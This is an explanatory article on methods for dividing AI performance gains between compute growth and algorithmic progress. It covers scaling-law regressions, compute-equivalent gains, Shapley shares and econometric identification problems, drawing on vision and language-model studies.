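# Regression and Shapley methods for dividing AI progress between compute and algorithms

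## Three ways to state how much algorithms contributed

Researchers try to work out how much of the progress in artificial intelligence (AI) came from larger inputs and how much from better methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three drivers: computing power, algorithms and data. It estimates that computing power for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and that algorithmic efficiency improves two to six times a year. Developers usually change all three drivers at once, so a model's performance alone does not show how much each one contributed. Algorithmic progress is the part of the improvement that more computing power, more data and larger models do not explain.

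Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported two results from a single study of language models. The computing power needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, much faster than hardware improves. Yet algorithms accounted for only 5–40% of the performance gains, and larger inputs for the remaining 60–95%. These results can both be true because the halving time measures how fast algorithms improved, not their share of the total gains.

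### Inputs, performance and the scaling law

A current AI model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters step by step until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, called the training data. For a language model, the examples are text, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this process takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

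Performance can be measured in several units. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average, over a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each actual next token. Its perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower is better for both. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and a perplexity of 10.

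Benchmark accuracy is the fraction of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly. It cannot exceed 100%, and guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options per question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore models score as an S-shaped function of capability, flat where the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy for the system and roughly straight in between. Analysts often straighten the curve by converting an accuracy p into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, despite being half as large in percentage points.

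A scaling law is a fitted relation between loss and the inputs to training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, the study behind Epoch AI's two results, start from a widely used version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the model-size term and leave the data term unchanged. An economist would call this equation a production function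 because it gives an output from the quantities of inputs.

### The compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose a laboratory trains two models with 10²² FLOP each, one using an old method and the other a new method, and the new method gives the lower loss. The laboratory estimates that the old method would need 4 × 10²² FLOP to reach that loss. The compute-equivalent gain of the new method is the ratio of the two amounts, 4.

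Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure the gain from an enhancement as C′/C. Here C is the model's compute, and C′ is the estimated compute at which the model without the enhancement would match its enhanced performance at C. The definition requires training to be optimal throughout, so that C is the least compute that could have produced the original performance. Otherwise, the ratio would also count any compute the old recipe wasted as part of the gain.

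Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. In the example, the new method turns 10²² FLOP of physical compute into 4 × 10²² FLOP of effective compute. If the laboratory also triples its physical compute, effective compute rises to 12 × 10²² FLOP. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger hardware investments and more efficient algorithms for the field as a whole. It estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and describes this estimate as conservative.

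A single multiplier is accurate only if the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Epoch AI, in a newsletter essay, pictures this as a graph of capability against compute on which the new method shifts the whole line left without changing its slope. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so that the new method with C/f(C) compute matches the old method with C. A published multiplier is then the value of f at one chosen amount of compute.

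The estimate also depends on the performance level chosen as the target. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu showed in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that this pace could vary by around a factor of ten with an easier or harder target. Algorithms seem to have contributed little when an old method can reach the target with a little more compute, and nearly everything when the target is so hard that the old method may not reach it with any realistic amount.

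### The Solow residual and the Shapley value

Economists faced a similar problem decades earlier. A country's output grows when it has more machines and workers, but also when the same machines and workers produce more. Growth accounting separates these sources. *Growth Accounting* (Hulten, 2009) describes Robert Solow's 1957 version, which subtracts the growth rates of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of national income, from the growth rate of output. The remainder is called the Solow residual. For example, if output grows by 3%, capital by 4% with a weight of 0.3, and labour by 1% with a weight of 0.7, then capital and labour account for 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points of growth, and the residual is 1.1 points.

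The residual measures technical change only if the account contains every other input and measures it correctly. If the account includes the number of workers but not their education, the effect of better schooling will end up in the residual. The economist Moses Abramovitz called an early version of the residual "a measure of our ignorance".

Regressions of AI performance on compute, parameters, data and time apply the same reasoning to a different kind of output, but they get their weights differently. Solow could take his from prices by assuming that markets pay each input what it adds to output. No market pays for compute or data according to the accuracy each one adds, so AI researchers have to estimate the weights from a collection of models with different inputs and release dates. This is closer to an older technique, the production function with a time index, which Hulten notes economists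 usually credit to Jan Tinbergen in 1942. The regression term for the release date is the time trend, and it corresponds to Solow's residual. Like the residual, it can combine several sources of improvement. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their language-model estimates cannot separate better algorithms from better training data, and Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" for much the same reason.

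A gain is harder to divide when its causes interact. If a new method helps a large model more than a small one, its apparent contribution depends on whether one adopts it before or after enlarging the model. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, averages over every possible order of changing the factors from old to new, one at a time. A factor's Shapley value is the average rise in performance when that factor changes.

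### Rate, share and variance share

These methods can answer three different questions. A rate is how fast algorithms save compute. A share, or more exactly the algorithmic share, is the fraction of a particular performance gain that algorithms caused. A variance share is how much of the difference among a set of models a given factor explains. The simplest regression of performance on compute and time is enough to show how the rate and the share come apart:

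y = a + b ln C + c t

Performance y is on a scale where higher is better, such as log-odds. C is training compute, t is the release date in years, and a is a constant. The coefficient b is the gain in y per unit of ln C, and the time trend c is the gain in y from one more year of progress at the same compute.

To find the rate, compare two models with equal compute and release dates one year apart. The later model is ahead by c. The earlier method can close that gap with compute alone if it multiplies its compute by a factor M such that b ln M = c, which gives

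M = exp(c/b)

M is the compute-equivalent gain per year. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.55, it is exp(1.1), or about 3, so the compute needed for a fixed score falls to about a third each year and halves every seven to eight months. The formula does not include how much compute developers bought.

The share cannot do without that information. If compute grows by a factor g in a year, y rises by b ln g from compute and by c from algorithms, so the algorithmic share is

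c / (b ln g + c) = ln M / (ln g + ln M)

With M still at 3, the share is 44% if compute quadruples in a year and 32% if it grows tenfold. If compute does not grow, the share is 100%, even if algorithms improve very slowly.

Extrapolating Ho and colleagues' estimated rate for language models over 2014 to 2023 gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 22,000, but physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore supplied 42% of the growth in effective compute. The growth rates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* imply a share of 30% to 53%, depending on which end of its range for algorithms one uses. The 5–40% that Epoch AI reported is lower partly because it divides up the fall in predicted perplexity rather than the growth in effective compute, and that fall is not proportional to the logarithm of effective compute. A share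 is therefore incomplete without both the growth of compute and the scale on which the analyst measured the gain.

A variance share depends on yet another quantity, the spread of the models in the sample. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They regressed the log-odds of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, on its compute, release period and developer. Their work contains all three kinds of answer about the progress that developers had in common:

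- **Rate:** the coefficient for the latest release period is 0.69 and the coefficient for compute is 0.79. Because they use base-10 logarithms, the compute-equivalent gain between the earliest and latest periods is 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.
- **Share:** between the best model of the earliest period and the best of the latest, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Shared algorithmic progress supplied 0.7 of that, or 28%.
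- **Variance share:** shared algorithmic progress explained only 3–10% of the differences among models, depending on which models they included.

The last figure is small because the release dates cover only two and a half years, whereas compute varies widely, with a model at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. If all 809 models had come out in the same month, the release date would have explained none of the differences between them, however fast methods were improving.

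### Comparing domains that use different metrics

The choice among these measures matters when comparing domains. Image classification is measured by accuracy and language modelling by loss or perplexity, and points on one scale can't be converted into points on another. Davidson and colleagues adopted the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for this reason. The rate from a regression, c/b, has the same advantage, because multiplying every value of y by ten also multiplies b and c by ten and leaves their ratio unchanged.

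Algorithms' share of the gains is harder to compare across domains than it looks, because it also depends on how fast compute grew in each. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year in domain X and a factor of two in domain Y, while the compute used grows tenfold a year in X and 30% a year in Y. Algorithms are improving faster in X, but they account for 32% of the gains there and 73% in Y.

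## Regressions of performance on compute, data, parameters and time

The formula M = exp(c/b) requires values for b, the gain from more compute, and c, the gain from a later release date. A laboratory could find both by training old and new methods at many scales, but that is expensive, so researchers usually fit an equation to published results. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classifiers, and Ho and colleagues did it for language models. Their equations are more complicated than a straight line because performance levels off near its limit and because a model with plenty of compute can still lack data.

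Erdil and Besiroglu were partly responding to an earlier method that needs no fitted equation.

### Retraining models to the same accuracy

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared the compute that successive image classifiers needed to reach the same accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of their copy of AlexNet. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

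For most of the later designs, they trained open-source versions from scratch with standard settings and noted how many epochs, or passes through the training images, each one needed to reach the target. Compute is the product of the number of epochs, the number of images and the operations per image. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, ShuffleNet v2 25 times less, and EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, 44 times less. EfficientNet-b0 reached the target in 22 times fewer epochs, with half as many operations per epoch.

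The resulting halving time of about 16 months means the required compute fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. For a higher target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of the 2015 classifier ResNet-50, the halving time was 17 months. Progress was much faster in machine translation, where a 2017 model matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute, a halving every six months.

Hernandez and Brown also used their result to estimate the growth in effective compute, meaning how much more compute the methods of 2012 would need to match the models of 2018, allowing for more parameters, more data and some tuning but no new ideas. The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and algorithms had become 25 times more efficient, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold.

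The direct method's results still depend on some experimental choices. Training normally reduces the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, in a few abrupt steps. When Hernandez and Brown reduced it smoothly instead, the measured savings often rose two- to fourfold, although the models' final accuracy hardly changed. The 44-fold figure also depends on how long AlexNet's developers trained it. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and stopping there would have reduced the saving to 30-fold.

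A larger limitation is that the method can only measure savings made after a model has first reached the target. Nobody scaled up the methods of 2011 until they matched AlexNet, so the 44-fold figure leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved. Hernandez and Brown think that such first-time achievements probably account for more progress than the savings they observed. They suggest using scaling laws to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed. A regression can also provide this estimate, but the result depends on the equation used.

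### The equation for image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu model accuracy as the product of two terms, one for effective compute and one for effective data:

P = σ(u) × σ(v)

u = α₁ + α_year (Y − 2012) + α_compute ln(compute)

v = β₁ + β_year (Y − 2012) + β_data ln(data)

P is top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the fraction of images for which the model's first guess is correct. Y is the year of publication. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is the inverse of the log-odds and turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Either term can therefore limit accuracy. For example, if σ(v) is 0.8, no amount of compute can raise accuracy above 80%.

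They measure compute relative to AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and data relative to its 1.28 million training images, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. They fit the equation to the log-odds of accuracy and assume normally distributed errors.

The equation looks unlike the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, but the two are close when accuracy is high. For large u, σ(u) is approximately 1 − e^(−u), so the error rate becomes

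1 − P ≈ e^(−u) + e^(−v) = A(Y)/compute^α_compute + B(Y)/data^β_data

This is a scaling law in which Erdil and Besiroglu replaced the model-size term with a compute term because it fitted better. A(Y) and B(Y) shrink exponentially with the year of publication, so better methods reduce the errors due to limited compute and limited data but don't change the exponents.

### Fitting the equation to published results

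Erdil and Besiroglu extended a 2020 dataset of 124 computer vision models, taking at most three models from any paper. They left out re-implementations of older models, whose reported accuracy they found unreliable, and models found by automated search over designs, which probably scale differently. Most papers do not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it either by counting operations or from the training time, the hardware's peak speed and an assumed utilisation rate, often 30%.

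The dataset was too small to determine the effect of data reliably, so the regression uses priors, which are assumptions made before fitting about the likely size of each coefficient. Each prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, with a variance of 1 for the constants α₁ and β₁ and 0.09 for the four slopes. These priors pull the estimates towards zero unless the data clearly support a different value.

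They chose the variances that gave the best predictions in leave-one-out cross-validation. This procedure fits the equation to all the models except one, predicts the one left out, and repeats this for every model.

| | Effective compute | Effective data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.889 | 1.783 |
| Each year after 2012 | 0.159 (0.028 to 0.212) | 0.019 (−0.036 to 0.089) |
| Each unit of ln(compute) or ln(data) | 0.154 (0.075 to 0.229) | 0.063 (0.038 to 0.089) |

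The ranges in brackets come from a bootstrap, in which Erdil and Besiroglu drew 100 datasets at random from the original, refitted the equation to each, and recorded how much the coefficients varied. They label the ranges 95% intervals in one place and 90% in another. The usual formulas for standard errors were unreliable because quite different sets of coefficients fitted the data almost equally well. Without priors, about 5% of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic coefficients for data.

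For AlexNet, u is 0.889 and v is 1.783, so the predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%. Ten times as much compute would raise this to 66%, and ten times as many images would raise it to 62%. One year of better methods, with the same compute and images, would raise it to 64%. Nearly all of the gain from better methods comes from using compute better, since the year coefficient for data is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

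### From the coefficients to a doubling time

To turn the coefficients into a rate, write t for the years since 2012 and combine the two terms in u that change:

α_compute ln(compute) + α_year t = α_compute ln[compute × exp(α_year t/α_compute)]

The expression in square brackets is effective compute. In one year, the gain from better methods is exp(α_year/α_compute), which has the same form as exp(c/b). With the estimates in the table, it is exp(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. Effective compute doubles when exp(α_year t/α_compute) reaches 2, so the doubling time is

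T = ln 2 × α_compute/α_year = 0.693 × 0.154/0.159 = 0.67 years

That is a doubling time of 8.1 months. Erdil and Besiroglu report 8.95 months because they average the doubling times from all the bootstrap samples. When a sample gives a year coefficient near zero, its doubling time is very long and raises the average. Their 95% interval is 3.55 to 25.40 months, which corresponds to yearly gains from tenfold down to 1.4-fold.

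They also describe the ratio α_year/α_compute as growth in effective compute of about 101% a year. This rate is continuously compounded, so it multiplies effective compute by e^1.01, or about 2.7, over a year, rather than doubling it.

The equation assumes that methods improved at the same pace throughout. A separate coefficient for each year would avoid this assumption, but there were too few models, especially from the early years, to estimate so many coefficients. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against taking their result as evidence that the pace was constant.

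### Why the two estimates for vision differ

The regression gives a halving time of about nine months, and retraining gave 16. Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations. One is that Hernandez and Brown chose an easy target, which makes algorithmic progress look slower. To show how much the target matters, they estimated halving times for several levels of accuracy:

| Target top-1 accuracy | Halving time of required compute |
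|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

The logistic terms can produce this pattern. With AlexNet's 1.28 million images and the methods of 2012, σ(v) is 0.856, so accuracy cannot exceed about 86%. For a target of 60%, far below this limit, the coefficients give a halving time of 7.6 months from 2012, close to the figure in the table. Near the limit, the older method needs a huge amount of extra compute to make up for using data slightly less well, so each year of progress seems to save far more compute. The methods of 2012 could not reach 88% with that dataset, however much compute they used.

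However, the choice of target cannot explain most of the gap. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was about 63%, and the table's halving time for a 60% target is still less than half of 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also found almost no difference between their AlexNet and ResNet-50 targets.

The other explanation is that retrained copies of old models benefit from newer software libraries, which hides some of the progress since 2012. This explanation is also only partial, because a faster library shortens training without changing the number of operations. It therefore affects the regression only where Erdil and Besiroglu estimated compute from training time.

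Another difference is that Hernandez and Brown trained most of their models with similar settings, so their estimate measures better designs but may miss improvements in how developers train them. The regression includes both because it uses the accuracy that each paper originally reported. The two results may not conflict, since Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months lies well inside the regression's interval.

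### The equation for language models

Ho and colleagues begin with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. They assume that better methods make each parameter and each token more useful, at constant rates g_N and g_D:

N_eff = N exp(g_N t)

D_eff = D exp(g_D t)

N_eff is the effective number of parameters, D_eff the effective amount of data, and t the number of years since a reference date. Replacing N and D in the scaling law with these effective quantities gives

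L = (A/N^α_param) exp(−α_year t) + (B/D^β_data) exp(−β_year t)

where α_year = α_param g_N and β_year = β_data g_D. This is the same device as in the vision equation, since each source of error shrinks exponentially with time. The main version omits the irreducible loss E, which Ho and colleagues could not estimate well from their data. Including it changed the doubling time only slightly, from 8.4 to 8.8 months.

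"Algorithmic progress in language models" uses results for more than 400 models on three standard language modelling tests: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which are drawn from Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. The results came from about 200 papers and from new tests of 25 models. Only 231 models had all the necessary information, namely perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size. The main analysis keeps at most three models from each paper, which removes about 50 more.

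### Choosing among ninety specifications

There are many reasonable ways to write the equation, because better methods might save parameters, data or both, and some coefficients might differ between the three tests. Ho and colleagues tried 15 forms, a few of which also let the exponents change over time. They combined each form with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that works much like the priors in the vision study. They compared the roughly 90 resulting specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation.

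Ho and colleagues preferred a form they call model 7. It has separate values of A and B for each test, because some texts are harder to predict than others, but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. Its mean squared error on held-out models was 0.0486, and it explained about 91% of the variation among them. Model 10, which allows a different rate of progress on each test, did slightly better, at 0.0485. They chose model 7 because it has fewer coefficients and gives a single rate of progress.

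A comparable equation with no time trend had an error of at least 0.063. A model's release date therefore helps predict its loss, even when its size and data are known.

The case for model 7 is weaker in the revised paper, which Ho and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024. They report errors of 0.048 for model 7 and 0.042 for model 10, so choosing a single rate reduces accuracy somewhat.

Ho and colleagues also tested an equation that uses only total compute, much like the simple regression of performance on compute and time. It gave doubling times of one to five months, which they consider implausible. One fault is that it leaves out how a developer divides compute between parameters and data, so it predicts the same loss for a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ tokens as for a model with 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens.

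In the first version of the paper, the compute-only equation also predicted very badly, with an error of 0.72. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues report an error of about 0.055, close to model 7's 0.048, so the main argument against the equation is now its unrealistic form.

### Adding parameter efficiency and data efficiency

In the first version of the paper, Ho and colleagues estimate these coefficients for model 7:

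| | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling exponent | 0.068 | 0.040 |
| Year coefficient | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Growth in efficiency (year coefficient/exponent) | 0.06 a year | 0.90 a year |
| Doubling time | about 12 years | about 9 months |

To get a single figure for compute, they use the approximation that training takes 6ND operations. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute:

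g_C = g_N + g_D

A doubling time is ln 2 divided by a growth rate, so the equivalent rule for doubling times is

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

The coefficients in the table give g_C = 0.96 and a doubling time of 8.7 months. The median across bootstrap samples is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

This sum is also a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a new model has N parameters and is trained on D tokens. According to the equation, the method from a year earlier reaches the same loss with N exp(g_N) parameters and D exp(g_D) tokens, which takes exp(g_N + g_D) times as much compute. If the new model's compute is divided optimally between parameters and data, the older method can't reach that loss with less compute than this, because the trade-off between effective parameters and effective data is the same for both.

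Ho and colleagues checked the rule numerically. They calculated how much the loss falls when compute doubles and a developer divides it optimally, then how long better methods would take to produce the same fall. The result was 8.6 months, almost the same as before.

The fit is weak evidence about whether data efficiency or parameter efficiency improved, but it gives a more certain estimate of their combined progress. Although neither year coefficient differs significantly from zero, their sum was positive in 95% of bootstrap samples. The two coefficients are negatively correlated, so samples with more progress from parameters tend to have less from data. Epoch AI adds that small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the gain from data efficiency to parameter efficiency, while the overall rate stayed much more stable.

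The result is also sensitive to the exponents, because each growth rate has an exponent in its denominator. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the data exponent is about 0.37 in experiments instead of 0.04, so the 0.04 estimate may be biased.

Ho and colleagues define D as the size of the training dataset, but the approximation 6ND requires the number of tokens that the model processes, which is larger if training passes through the dataset several times. When they switched to tokens processed and dropped the models with an unknown number of passes, the median doubling time fell from 8.4 to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9 months. When they instead kept those models and assumed a single pass for each, the median was 9.1 months. All these intervals overlap, but the median depends heavily on how one handles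 the missing pass counts.

### How the language estimate changed

The abstract of the first version gives a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference version's abstract gives the same central estimate, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% interval from the same analysis, so the uncertainty grew by more than the difference in widths shows.

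The two abstracts also describe different calculations. The interval of 5 to 14 months covers the uncertainty within model 7 alone, while the interval of 2 to 22 months combines several forms of the equation. The conference version contains enough detail to compare like with like:

| | First version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Model 7, median | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |
| Model 7, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 2.4 to 14.8 months |
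| Combined forms, median | 7.8 months | 7.5 months |
| Combined forms, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 months | 0.9 to 24.6 months |

Ho and colleagues attribute the changes to correcting errors in their data after a second check and to combining results differently. The first version pooled the ten specifications that predicted best, several of which could share the same form and differ only in regularisation. The conference version takes the best specification of each form, which better represents the uncertainty about which form is right.

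Halving times of 2 to 22 months correspond to annual gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold, so the estimate of eight months is in the middle of a very wide range.

Ho and colleagues also made a direct check by comparing models from different years that reached similar perplexity. In the first version of the paper, this gave halving times of 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months for three levels of performance. The conference version reports 11.7 and 16.6 months for two levels. Between the versions, the direct estimates became longer on the whole, while model 7's became shorter. Both new direct estimates lie outside model 7's 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, but within the wider interval for the combined forms. This is a reason for caution about model 7, but there are too few models at each level to show that it is wrong.

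After publication, Whitfill found a bug in the paper's code. Epoch AI did not publish revised figures, but reported in 2026 that correcting the bug did not change the numbers very much.

### When a regression estimates a compute-equivalent gain

The ratio of a year coefficient to a compute coefficient is an estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. Regressions and compute equivalents are therefore not rival ways to measure doubling times, though they are often described as rival measures of progress. Hernandez and Brown retrained models to estimate this gain, while regressions estimate it from models that developers trained for other purposes.

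The ratio equals the gain exactly only if better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, as any single multiplier requires. If they change the exponents instead, one can still solve the fitted equation for the compute the old method would need, but only for a stated target.

The older method must also be allowed more data, not just more compute. Ho and colleagues build this into their rule by adding the two growth rates. The nine-month figure for vision leaves out the small improvement in data efficiency. Starting from AlexNet and limited to the same 1.28 million images, a 2012 method would need about 3.0 times as much compute to match one year of progress, rather than the 2.8 times that the ratio gives. The difference is small there but grows without limit as accuracy approaches the maximum that the dataset allows.

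A regression becomes a separate method when the analyst uses it to answer a different question. One such question is how much log-odds or loss improves each year when the inputs stay the same. Another is what share of a gain came from algorithms, which the analyst estimates with a Shapley calculation.

Noise can make the two methods disagree even when they estimate the same quantity. Direct comparisons between a few published models are especially unstable. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed for similar performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. A regression avoids such results by pooling many models, but its estimates can be wrong if its equation is wrong.

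Epoch AI also lists the results of a 2025 study, again led by Ho, that applied both approaches to more recent language models. The main statistical model gave a 6-fold gain per year, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models. A simpler regression gave a 20-fold gain, and direct observation gave a 10-fold gain, with estimates from 2 to 400. The central estimate therefore depended more on the choice of equation than on the choice between regression and direct observation.

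## Whether the time trend measures algorithmic progress

To estimate the rate of algorithmic progress, a regression has to separate the effect of a later release date from the effect of larger inputs. This is difficult because developers increased the inputs and improved their methods over the same years. Even if the regression separated the two effects correctly, the estimated effect of release date would include every improvement the analyst did not measure, such as cleaner training data.

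### When compute grows in step with time

Take the simple equation y = a + b ln C + c t, and suppose that compute grows at a perfectly steady rate. If C stands for compute relative to its level at t = 0, then ln C = g t, where g is a continuously compounded growth rate. Substituting this into the equation gives

y = a + (bg + c) t

An analyst can now estimate only the sum bg + c, which is the total yearly rise in performance. Every combination of b and c with the same sum fits equally well. For example, if compute quadruples every year, g is ln 4, or 1.39. If performance also rises by 1.24 a year, all three rows of this table fit the data perfectly:

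| Compute coefficient b | Time trend c | Compute-equivalent gain per year, exp(c/b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | about 125 |

Adding more models that follow the same trend would not help to choose between the rows.

Real samples are less extreme because developers release both small and large models in the same year. A regression estimates b from these differences, that is, from the part of ln C that the release date does not predict. If r is the correlation between ln C and the release date, the variance of the estimate of b is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with no correlation. That factor is about 5 when r is 0.9 and about 50 when r is 0.99.

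Errors in b also cause errors in c. The data usually determine the sum bg + c quite well, so a regression that underestimates b will overestimate c. Both errors raise the ratio c/b and therefore the apparent rate of algorithmic progress.

### An impossibility theorem from economics

Economists met a related problem when they studied why firms replace workers with machines. A firm may do so because machines have become cheaper or because new technology has made them more useful. The elasticity of substitution measures the response to prices, as the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. The bias of technical change measures how much new technology favours one input over the other.

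*Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, 1978) contains the classic result on separating the elasticity of substitution from the bias of technical change. According to *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), it proved that time series of output, inputs and marginal products (the extra output from one more unit of an input) cannot identify the elasticity on their own. Economists also need changes in input prices that are independent of the bias of technical change. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022) compares the problem to estimating a demand curve from prices and quantities alone, when shifts in supply or in demand could have produced the same data.

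The theorem is about how one input substitutes for another, so it does not directly rule out estimating c/b. Its closest counterpart in AI is the division of progress between parameter efficiency and data efficiency, which the language-model regression could not determine reliably. But estimating c/b involves the same difficulty, because a single history of inputs and outputs could reflect movement along a production function or a shift of the whole function. An analyst can separate the two only by restricting how the function may shift.

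A steady time trend is a restriction of this kind. Economists often use one to stand in for biased technical change, but Grossman and Oberfield object that this way of handling the problem "simply assumes it away". Klump, McAdam and Willman (2004), in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US*, use an explicit restriction to get round the theorem. They assume that the growth of labour and capital efficiency follows a flexible formula, which allows progress to be steady or to slow down. With US data for 1953 to 1998, they estimate an elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7. The earlier US studies they surveyed found values below, at and above 1, partly because the researchers assumed different kinds of technical change.

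Unlike economists who have only a single national time series, AI researchers can compare many models from the same year. But the comparison is fair only if the developers who used more compute did not also have better or worse methods than the others.

### When input choices depend on the quality of the methods

Jacob Marschak and William Andrews raised this issue for firms in 1944. A firm's decisions depend on its productivity, which an economist cannot observe. If more productive firms hire more workers, a regression will attribute some of the output that came from higher productivity to the workers. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu (2018), in *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change*, add that a time trend may not be a meaningful average when firms differ greatly and constantly enter and leave the market.

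Whitfill applied the argument to AI. The language-model regression treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given date, an assumption that its lead researcher, Anson Ho, called "clearly false" in Epoch AI's 2026 review. Whitfill allows the methods to differ. In his model, each token of training data becomes more useful by the factor

q = exp(ρt + ε)

Here ρ is the true yearly rate of progress, and ε is how far one developer's methods are ahead of or behind the trend. By definition, ε averages zero and has no correlation with time. To keep the algebra short, Whitfill considers only the data term of the scaling law. With D for dataset size and β for the data exponent, taking logarithms gives

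ln L = ln B − β ln D − βρt − βε

The analyst does not observe ε, so the regression leaves out the last term. If developers with better methods also use more data, then models with large datasets have a lower loss partly because of those methods, but the regression attributes the whole difference to the data. It therefore overestimates β and underestimates ρ. If developers with better methods use less data, it underestimates β and overestimates ρ.

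Whitfill also derives the size of the error. Let S be the covariance of ln D and ε. Let h be the yearly growth rate of dataset size, and V the variance of ln D that remains after subtracting this trend. In a large sample, the estimated rate minus the true rate is

bias = −(ρ + h) × S/(V + S)

Whitfill proves that the bias has the opposite sign to S, assuming that datasets grow over time, that more data and better methods both reduce the loss, and that V + S is positive.

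Rearranging the formula shows that the regression's estimate of ρ + h, the growth rate of effective data, is the true value times V/(V + S), while its estimate of β is the true value times (V + S)/V. The two errors cancel in the product β(ρ + h), which is the total yearly fall in ln L. As with perfectly steady compute growth, the regression gets the total right but may divide it wrongly between inputs and methods. A given covariance causes larger errors when V is small, which happens when dataset size closely follows the release date.

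S could be positive or negative. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because companies that are good at handling data tend to be good at training too. But a company with much better algorithms might release the leading model after training on a modest dataset, and then have little reason to pay for a larger one.

### How large the selection bias could be

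Whitfill tested the theorem with a simulation that used the actual dataset sizes and release years from the language-model study. He set β to 0.37 and the true rate of progress to 45% a year, about half the regression's earlier estimate for data efficiency. He then drew random values of ε that had a chosen correlation with ln D, and ran the regression on 1,000 simulated samples for each correlation.

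| Correlation between ln D and ε | Estimated rate (true rate 45%) | Implied doubling time (true value 18 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% a year | about 50 months |
| −0.5 | 93% a year | about 9 months |

These are continuously compounded rates. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes too seriously because they depend on how much developers' methods differ, which he had to assume. He set the standard deviation of ε to half the average progress since the starting year.

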